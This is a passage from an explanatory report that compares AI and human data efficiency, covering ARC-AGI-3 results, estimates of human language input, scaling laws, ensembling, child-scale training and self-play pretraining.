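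The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, and it is the right one for measuring progress since March. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to what a customer would use. Mixing scores from the two exaggerates the progress. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. The gap between Astra's scores on the two harnesses shows how much a model can gain from better memory with no change to its weights.

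With the provider's features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. This is strong evidence against any general claim that AI systems need more experience than people to learn a new task. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

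By November, several other models had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts scores from either harness, so these scores may not be directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Smaller models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that don't require interaction, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

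### Seeing, learning and preparation

A model may score low because it has trouble reading the grid, not because it learns badly. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one public game in several forms. When the grid was a long list of numbers, the model used more than 200 actions and failed. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and with an image, a description of the layout and the ability to run code, it needed only 6. People need about 10. Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap between the number list and the image versions is large.

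The benchmark's designers had argued that perception was not what limited the models' performance. Opus 4.6 had scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. But the Duke harness let the model run code on its past observations, which may have helped it read the grid as well as plan. In another game, the model scored zero with and without the harness. These results don't show how much of the early failure was due to poor learning.

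Preparation could also explain some of the later success. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model would need to learn less during the test. The designers suspect that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. When they tested Gemini 3, its reasoning used the puzzles' usual number code for colours, although the prompt never mentioned it. To reduce this risk, they made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones. Practice on similar games may still help, just as an experienced player picks up new games faster. That would be a real skill, but it might not carry over to learning an unfamiliar job.

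ARC Prize says that Astra's result doesn't show that it is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. The games also give unusually good feedback, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and reaching the next level shows that the player has understood enough to win. A playthrough of Earthborne Rangers takes hours, and a low score could be due to the deck, the tactics or an unlucky draw. This may be why the same generation of models does almost perfectly on ARC Prize's games but gains only a few objectives from practising the board game. Much of what an employee has to learn is more like the board game. A video editor, for example, may wait a week to find out how an episode did and still not know which cuts made the difference.

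## How much more data do models need than people?

GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than a person to learn a new ARC-AGI-3 game. But OpenAI had already trained it on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. How efficient a model looks depends on which data we count, and estimates of the human advantage in data efficiency range from a thousandfold to a millionfold.

### Counting the words

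Patel assumes, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day until the age of 18, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

He estimates that developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is about 50,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is nearly a million times. Many developers keep the number secret, but Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, roughly 70,000 times the human total, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3, roughly 170,000 times. These ratios compare tokens with words. A word is about 1.3 tokens, so converting the human total to tokens would lower the ratios by about a quarter.

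The number of words people take in varies a lot. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children who hear a lot of speech take in up to a million words a month, and those who hear little take in about 100,000. Reading two or three books a week adds some 10 million words a year. For the total by age 13, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a range of 50 to 200 million words, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to 1 billion. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for a person of college age.

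| Learner | Words heard and read | Llama 3.1's training text as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 2,500,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 250,000 |
| 13-year-old | 50 million to 1 billion | 15,000 to 300,000 |
| Person of college age | 350 million | 43,000 |
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | 37,500 |

Frank estimated that language models receive up to 100,000 times as much language data as children and at least 1,000 times as much as the most literate adults. His examples were older models such as GPT-3, which trained on half a trillion tokens. The gap has grown since because developers now train models on more text.

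In a 2026 conversation among the leaders of Google's Gemini project, one of them called human learning "a thousand times better" than a language model's, since a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime while models train on trillions. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* credits the remark to Noam Shazeer, but its speaker labels are unreliable and the speaker may have been his colleague Jeff Dean. The figure is lower than Patel's partly because it is based on about five times as many words per person. It also corresponds to only one trillion training tokens, much less than developers now use.

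All these ratios measure how much text developers use, which may be more than a model needs to match a person. One way to check is a common grammar test called BLiMP, which pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In *Reading Without a Reader*, a model with 410 million weights scored 80.5% after about 300 billion tokens. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports 81% for a model called GPT-BERT after only 10 million words, and 86% after 100 million. The two studies may not have run the test in exactly the same way, but some models can learn a lot of grammar from thousands of times less text than the first model used.

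Children still learn grammar from fewer words than models do. According to studies cited in the retrospective analysis, children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matched people on any of the grammar tests. Meaning seems even harder for models to learn than grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on the speech in videos of individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, their grammar improved acceptably, but their knowledge of word meanings and of the world improved less than that of models trained on synthetic text.

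### Children speed up

One reason for the gap may be that children get better at learning words as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old could say. The children spoke English, Norwegian or Japanese. He treats each word as a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears it. In simplified form, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t:

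odds ∝ t^κ

If κ is 1, every hearing counts equally and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says a given word. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At the lowest estimate, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550, so if a one-year-old has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saying a word, a two-year-old has about a 60% chance.

Frank also trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed close to 1. He suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing improve, and because they use words they know to work out new ones. But the evidence that children speed up is a statistical fit to parents' reports, which also reflect how well a child can speak, so it can't establish the cause. Much larger models can use a new word after seeing it once in the context window,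 which these small models may not have been able to do.

### Do the senses make up the difference?

Children see, hear and touch the things that words refer to, so a count of words leaves out most of their experience. Converting that experience into tokens requires deciding which information to include.

The low estimate comes from a survey by Zheng and Meister, described in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), of how much information people use in tasks such as typing. The survey counts only information that changes the outcome, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The rate was about 10 bits a second across very different tasks. The high estimate comes from neuroscientists who in 2006 used recordings from guinea pigs to estimate that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A person is awake for about 380 million seconds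 in 18 years. If a token carries about 4 bits, the totals are as follows.

| What we count | Total by age 18, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Information that changes the outcome of a task | 1 billion |
| Patel's estimate for all the senses | Tens to hundreds of billions |
| Everything that one retina sends | 950 trillion |

By the first count, a person gets a tiny fraction of a language model's data, but by the last count, they get far more than Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens. Neither count is a good measure of what there is to learn. Most of the retina's signal repeats what it sent a moment earlier. Zheng and Meister measured the information people use in a task, and people may learn from much that they don't act on. A full comparison would also have to include the images and video that many current models train on.

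Blind and deaf people provide a better test of whether the raw volume of data matters. Vision supplies most sensory data by almost any count, yet Patel points out that people born blind are generally not much less capable than sighted people, except at tasks that require sight. He adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent.

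This is strong evidence that the quantity of sensory data doesn't explain human efficiency. It doesn't show that people could learn from text alone, because blind people still hear, touch and move around, and deaf people still see. Helen Keller, who lost both sight and hearing at 19 months and later graduated from Radcliffe College, learned her first words by touch. A little experience that connects words to things may help a learner more than a lot of extra text.

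### What evolution can supply

The wiring of a newborn's brain isn't random. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and owes little to clever learning. A colt can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster parents of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. On this view, evolution resembles pretraining, and a childhood of 210 million words resembles fine-tuning.

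When one of the Gemini leaders raised this objection, another replied that our "source code is actually quite small". The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, so it carries at most 2 bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 0.78 GB

Patel's figure of 3 GB allows a whole byte per letter. A model with 27 billion weights is 54 GB, about 70 times the size of the genome, and frontier models are terabytes. File sizes exaggerate the difference a little, because language models store only 2 to 4 bits per weight. By that measure, the genome could hold as much as a model with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, but only if none of it were needed to build the rest of the body.

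The genome can't list the brain's connections either. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that such a list for the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain rules for wiring, such as which types of cell should connect.

Shuvaev and colleagues showed that compact rules can encode considerable skill. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, while training a second network, with only about 2,000 weights, to generate the weights of the first. The generated network recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% for a fully trained network. In a similar experiment with photographs, the generated network started at 76%, but from there it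 learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score.

Evolution may also have improved how people learn, which this experiment didn't test. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and objectives for the brain's learning process. Both could fit in a small genome. An innate interest in faces, for example, would direct a baby's attention to useful data without the genome having to store facts about particular people. If evolution did give people a better way of learning, that would explain why they learn more from each example than models do, but it wouldn't make the gap any smaller.

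### Breadth and a different task

A single language model can discuss tax law, write Python and translate between dozens of languages. Some of its training data goes toward this breadth, which no person has. But if Llama 3.1 had mastered 1,000 occupations that had nothing in common, its 15 trillion tokens would come to 15 billion for each, still about 70 times a person's 210 million words. Real occupations share a great deal, starting with language itself, so this division understates how much data the model had for each one. Breadth also can't explain why models trained on 100 million words or fewer fall short of people at grammar.

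Models also train on a different task, next-token prediction, and people are bad at it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million weights beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they did no better than the rest.

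Part of the gap may have come from the way the models' software splits text into tokens, which the participants had not studied. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, but that filter may also have helped people by leaving out many rare names. Five hours is also very little practice compared with a model's training. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) suggests that models may also do better because they store more general knowledge, and notes that a good predictor may still be poor at planning.

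Even a tiny model predicts text better than people do, yet people could hold a conversation and plan a project long before any model could, so equal prediction error would not mean equal ability. People need far less data than models to learn to converse or reason. The model is the more efficient learner if we measure prediction error, because no realistic amount of reading seems likely to bring a person up to GPT-3's level. Much of a model's training may go into predicting details that people never try to predict, such as the names in an obscure article.

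### Games without familiar cues

People start a new task with knowledge from other tasks, and researchers can use video games to measure how much that knowledge helps. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and fetches a key to open a door. They then changed how the game looked or worked and recruited 120 new players for each version, giving them no instructions.

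| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as enemies drawn as coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with empty space above, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
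| Objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

With all the visual cues hidden, people explored almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning systems of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with one of these systems on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions with the usual graphics and 6,500 when the graphics gave no clues. The system started from random weights and took about 4 million actions either way. Hiding the clues reduced the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. People still knew that games have goals and that arrow keys move things, so the remaining advantage doesn't prove that they have a better learning method.

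Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Later systems needed much less experience even without human knowledge. In 2021 EfficientZero, which learns to predict how a game will respond and uses the predictions to plan, beat the average performance of human testers across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. A well-known system from 2015 had used about 500 times as much play. A 2024 successor still scored lower than people on 11 of the 26 games, mostly those that required long exploration before any reward. These systems learned each game separately, so they show that deep learning can be efficient on a narrow task, but not that it can learn language from a child's experience.

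### From scratch, one skill, or one session

The game experiments compare adults with networks that start untrained. Many arguments about sample efficiency rest on similarly uneven comparisons because they treat three quantities as one.

| Quantity | Person | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Data to train from scratch | About 210 million words by age 18, plus sensory experience | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
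| Data to add one skill to a trained learner | About 20 hours of practice to drive | Examples from at least hundreds of experts, by Patel's account, or many millions of miles for driving |
| Examples needed within a session | The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 | About half as many actions, for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features |

The claim that models learn as efficiently as people and the claim that they need a million times more data can both be right, if the first is about learning from examples within a session and the second is about training from scratch.

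Learning to drive is the usual example of adding a skill. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. By 2026 Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a driver, about 330,000 times as far as the teenager. Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, about 17 million times as far as the teenager.

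But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Patel says that even counting those years, the gap is at least three to four orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles would take 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as long, and Tesla's 10 billion would take about 3,600 times as long. Patel's figure fits Tesla's fleet but not Waymo's road miles. Waymo's gap would be wider if it included the billions of simulated miles Waymo also trains on, but both companies' gaps would be narrower if they don't train on every mile their cars drive.

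The companies also have a harder goal than the teenager. New drivers crash often, while a company needs a network that handles rare dangers well enough to drive thousands of cars and is small enough to run inside each one. A fairer test would give 20 hours of driving practice to a model that had already learned from video, text and simulated movement. Nobody appears to have shown that such a model could drive as well as a new driver, although it would save the industry a lot of money. The lack of such a result seems better evidence of a real human advantage than the ratio of miles.

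Patel sees the same problem in office work. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language, but he says AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try it once or twice. If he is right, neither evolution nor a slow start can fully explain the gap, because these models have already finished pretraining. But his evidence is mostly about what companies buy. They may pay for more examples than a model needs because they want it to be reliable and can spread the cost over many users.

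Models come closest to people when learning within a session, as Astra's results show. But this ability comes from pretraining on a vast amount of text. Frank noted in 2023 that language models trained on human-like amounts of data showed no in-context learning. By contrast, even a child who has heard relatively little speech can learn the rules of a new board game.

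## Can the data gap be closed by larger models or better training?

Larger models usually need fewer tokens to reach a given level of performance, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI* Patel argues that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data. That limit would also apply to a model as large as the human brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to one weight, models would have to grow only 20-fold to match the brain.

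### What unlimited size would save

His argument relies on a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error from its size and its amount of training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to work out the best-known one, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error per token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is the error from having too little data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they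 shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can afford a larger model only by training it on less text. The best split is the point where 1% more weights would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, the size term equals β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to fill the space it leaves, so a smaller amount of data D′ gives the same loss if

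B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β, which means D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, the saving is a factor of 8.5. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found problems with the original fit and re-estimated the constants from the published data. They got A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which lowers the saving to a factor of 7.1.

| Starting model | New model | Data saved (original constants) | Data saved (refit) |
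|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of computing | 20 times more weights | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Best split of computing | Unlimited weights | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens | Unlimited weights | 55 times | 166 times |

The last row shows that the saving depends on the starting point. Meta trained its small Llama on far more text than the best split requires, because small models are cheap to run. A much larger model could match it with much less text. But Llama's 15 trillion tokens are about 70,000 times what a person hears and reads by 18, so even a 166-fold saving would leave a gap of more than 400 times.

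Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, which is plausible. The formula can't establish this, because it only gives the data a model needs to match another model's loss, and people predict text worse than even small models do. With the original constants, a model of unlimited size trained on a person's 210 million words would have a loss of about 3.5, meaning it would typically give the right token a probability of 3%. A model with only 125 million weights would do better after 300 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.7 and a typical probability of 7%. A model with a loss of 3.5 might still reason well, just as people do despite predicting text poorly. Researchers can only find out by training models on small amounts of text and testing what they can do.

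The formula also describes only one way of training, in which the model sees each piece of text once. It can't predict what would happen if developers trained on the same text repeatedly or changed how the model learns from it. The largest models used to derive the formula had about 16 billion weights, so taking N to infinity is a long extrapolation.

### Training repeatedly on the same text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that computing power for pretraining has been growing about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web has been growing by only 3%. The researchers therefore asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and as much computing power as it could use. They used 200 million tokens from the web, slightly less language than a person takes in by age 18.

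The obvious approach is to go over the text many times with a large model. This helps at first, but then the model overfits, which means that it memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers chose the best number of passes for each. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

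P · (R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

R is the number of passes over the text, U is the number of different tokens in it, and the other letters are fitted constants. The penalty is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes, a larger model or less text. So when text is scarce, adding weights can make the model worse, which the original law doesn't allow for.

Kim and colleagues reduced overfitting with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. The best setting for their larger models was over 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, and they estimated that a model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained the standard way. They calculated that the standard method would need 2.29 times as much text to match the lower figure.

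They did better by training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text, and averaging cancels some of their individual errors. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Deep learning can therefore get more from a given amount of data than it would by only making a single model larger.

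An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each needed 3.75 times less text than the standard method. Kim and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would need 5.17 times less, but they got this figure by fitting a curve to the estimated end points of other curves.

Saving data this way takes far more computation. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. A single pass with a model of the size Chinchilla recommends, about 10 million weights, would take around 11,000 times fewer. Running the finished system can take less computation than running an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained one model with 300 million weights partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

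*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build an ensemble with less computation. The method repeatedly raises and lowers the step size while a model trains, and saves a copy at each low point. Each new copy learns partly from the text and partly from the previous copy's predictions. The method then uses separate text to decide how much each copy's predictions should count. With a model of 1.8 billion weights and 100 million tokens, it took about 56 passes through the text to match an ordinary ensemble that took 256.

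| Method | Text | Models | Passes in total | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | One with 1.4 billion weights | 8 | 2.09 times |
| Ensemble (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | Five with 1.4 billion weights | About 80 | 3.75 times |
| Ensemble (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | Eight with 1.8 billion weights | 256 | About 10 times |
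| Saved copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | Up to 480 copies with 1.8 billion weights | 960 | About 12.9 times |

The two groups' figures aren't comparable because their baselines differ. Kim and colleagues measured savings against a standard method they had already tuned for repeated text, while Mandal and colleagues used the baseline of a benchmark run by Q Labs, the company where most of them work. Returns also diminish quickly, as increasing the number of passes from 256 to 960 raised the saving only from about 12 times to 12.9 times.

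When data is limited, more computing can make results worse. Baron, Berman and colleagues found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) that with earlier recipes for limited data, loss reaches its lowest point at a fairly small computing budget and then rises. They adjusted weight decay and step size to the size of the model and the number of passes over the data, and spent extra computing on more ensemble members. On 100 million tokens, loss fell from 3.35 to just under 3.20 and was still falling at the largest budget they tried. They don't estimate how much data this saves. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports further gains from hiding random parts of the input during training, so researchers have probably not exhausted the simple improvements.

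Even so, the savings are small compared with the gap. Multiplying the 8.5-fold saving from unlimited size by the 12.9-fold saving from saved copies gives about 110-fold, which is too high because it counts some of the benefit of large models twice. A saving of that size would reduce a 70,000-fold gap to about 640-fold, and a thousandfold gap, the lowest estimate, to about ninefold.

These methods also don't seem to change how fast models improve with more data. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found nearly the same scaling exponent, 0.23 to 0.24, for the standard method, strong weight decay and ensembles. If that holds at larger scales, ensembling would cut the data a frontier model needs by about the same factor as in these experiments. The exponents are rough estimates because each was fitted to only four dataset sizes.

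The resulting models are also still weak. The best system in *q0* answered 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing gives about 25%. Its copies had together gone through the 100 million training tokens 960 times. A teenager who has heard and read a similar amount of language would probably do much better.

Repetition and ensembling may save more data when a model has already been trained on a lot of it. Kim and colleagues further trained the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving, but some of the saving came from better training settings. Smaller, more frequent updates to the weights had already raised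 the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens was trained without this change.

### Training on a child's share of data

Children learn from less language than models do, and from a different kind. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, points out that adults speak to babies in short, clear sentences about things in front of them, while a language model might start with a technical manual. Babies tend to learn words such as "mommy" and "hi" first, whereas models start with the most frequent words, such as "on" and "his".

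This suggests training a model on easy text first and harder text later. Many teams tried that in the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023 to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, but it mostly failed in the first round. The teams that did best changed the network or the training task instead. The 2024 winner was GPT-BERT, which did well on grammar after only 10 million words. It learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next token.

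The 2024 organisers also found that entries using more computing power tended to score higher. Some of the progress on small datasets had therefore come from training longer, much as in the ensemble experiments. From 2025, they limited entrants to ten passes over the data. This limit makes the comparison with children fairer, because a child can't relive the same year hundreds of times, although people may replay some memories in sleep.

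Models trained on this little text still fall short of people, especially on meaning. No entry in the 2024 round's track for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models, although pictures might be expected to help with meaning.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested whether a network could learn word meanings from one child's experience. A boy in Australia had worn a head-mounted camera for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained the network on 61 hours of the video, with about 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more alike for frames and utterances that occurred together, and less alike for those that didn't. When the trained network was given a word such as "ball" or "car" and four pictures from the boy's recordings,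 it picked the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

That is close to the 67% scored by CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. But the test covered only 22 kinds of object, and the network could not talk or follow instructions. The recordings also contained only about 1% of the boy's waking hours, so he had far more to learn from than the network.

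Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained each network on up to 200 hours of video from a single child, without any text. On visual tests, the best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. So a general learning method can learn a fair amount about vision and some words from what a child sees and hears. *Baby Scale* covers more children and hours but has weaker results for word meanings, which suggests that meaning is harder to learn.

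### Can models make their own data?

Developers can also add synthetic data, training examples generated by a model or another program. Patel regards reinforcement learning as a form of synthetic data, because the model trains on its own successful attempts. He points out that reinforcement learning works only if the model already gets the answer right sometimes, so developers still need human examples to get it started in each new field.

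Adding synthetic text can also reduce the amount of human text a model needs. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again started with 200 million tokens from the web. They had a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopaedia, then trained a smaller model on the originals and rewrites together. Without the rewrites, a model would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to do as well. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this figure to 1.64. The best method instead split each original into pieces and inserted explanations of how each piece leads to the next, which raised the figure to 1.80.

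These savings don't show that a model can learn language from 200 million tokens plus text it generates itself. Llama had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the small model's real text, and some of what it learned may have reached the small model through the rewrites. Kim and colleagues argue that the benefit is more than copying from a better model, and expect that a model could eventually do its own rewriting. They didn't test that from scratch, because a model trained on so little text can't follow an instruction to rewrite a document.

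Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, used no human text for training at all. The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, Stanford and elsewhere, started with two small transformers with random weights. In each round of training:

1. The first model, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple programming language.
2. A computer runs the programs, and each outputs a series of numbers between 0 and 255.
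3. The second model, the learner, trains to predict the next number in each series.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for programs that helped the learner make the right kind of progress.

The reward measures whether learning from a series would change the learner's weights in similar directions to its earlier training. Series that the learner has already mastered barely change the weights, and random ones change them in unrelated directions, so both get little reward. Rewarding series for being hard to predict would favour random numbers, from which the learner can learn nothing.

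The generator soon produced recognisable patterns, including the Fibonacci sequence (each number is the sum of the previous two) by round 512. Among 164 million programs drawn at random, the only mathematical pattern found was simple counting, such as 1, 3, 5, 7.

As training went on, the learner got better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, although it had never trained on any of them. It also developed some in-context learning: after seeing enough examples in its context window, it could reverse a string of symbols or look up the item paired with another, almost without error. Frank had noted that language models trained on human-like amounts of text showed no in-context learning, but at least in simple forms, the ability doesn't seem to require trillions of words written by people.

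Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here D_c is the amount of information about a particular world, such as the names of its capital cities, and D_u is the amount of structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting. Self-play can increase only D_u. If ordinary pretraining uses much of its data to learn shared structure, then computation could replace that part of the data, and human text would be needed mainly for facts. As computation increased, the learner's loss fell at rates similar to those for models trained directly on real data, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't prove it.

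For text and computer code, though, training on sentences from an artificial grammar worked better than self-play. The learners had fewer than 25 million weights, and the researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings. According to Ynet's *פריצת הדרך הישראלית שעשויה לשנות את עולם ה-AI*, another experiment found that self-play helped a model learn faster when it later trained on real data. The most useful next step for the data gap would be to measure the size of that benefit in a large language model.

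### Better algorithms or better data?

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, compared language models built between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how fast algorithms had improved. They found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Given such rapid progress, one might expect better algorithms to have reduced the need for data already.

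But this is an estimate of compute efficiency, and a model can need less computing but more data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, had a quarter as many weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both took roughly the same amount of computing and Chinchilla was clearly better, so the change counts as algorithmic progress, even though Chinchilla used almost five times as much text. Ensembling saves text but uses far more computing.

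The estimate also depends on the scale at which researchers compare algorithms. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold improvement that the earlier study implied for the whole period. Individual inventions tested in small models accounted for an improvement of less than 100-fold. Gundlach's team attributed most of the rest to the transformer, which gained more from scale than the design it replaced. Ensembles and self-play might likewise save more or less data in frontier models than in the small models where researchers have tested them.

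Patel thinks that data has driven most of the recent progress. He notes that freely available models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months. Competitors can buy a commercial model's answers and train on them, but they can't see the methods used to build it. If those methods mattered most, he argues, catching up would be harder. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since competitors could also catch up because developers publish many of their methods and staff take knowledge with them when they change companies. Epoch's estimate can't settle whether data or algorithms mattered more, because it compares only computing and results. If a developer improved a model by filtering its training text better, the estimate would count the gain as better algorithms.

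Until recently, developers had little reason to train on less data. More text was easy to get, and it improved their models more reliably than most new ideas. The lack of progress on data efficiency is therefore weaker evidence of a fundamental limit than it looks. According to a 2024 forecast that Baron and colleagues cite, training sets would match the entire stock of public human-written text in 2026. If that is about right, the incentive to make models learn more from each word has only just become strong.

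## What does the similarity between language models and brain activity show?

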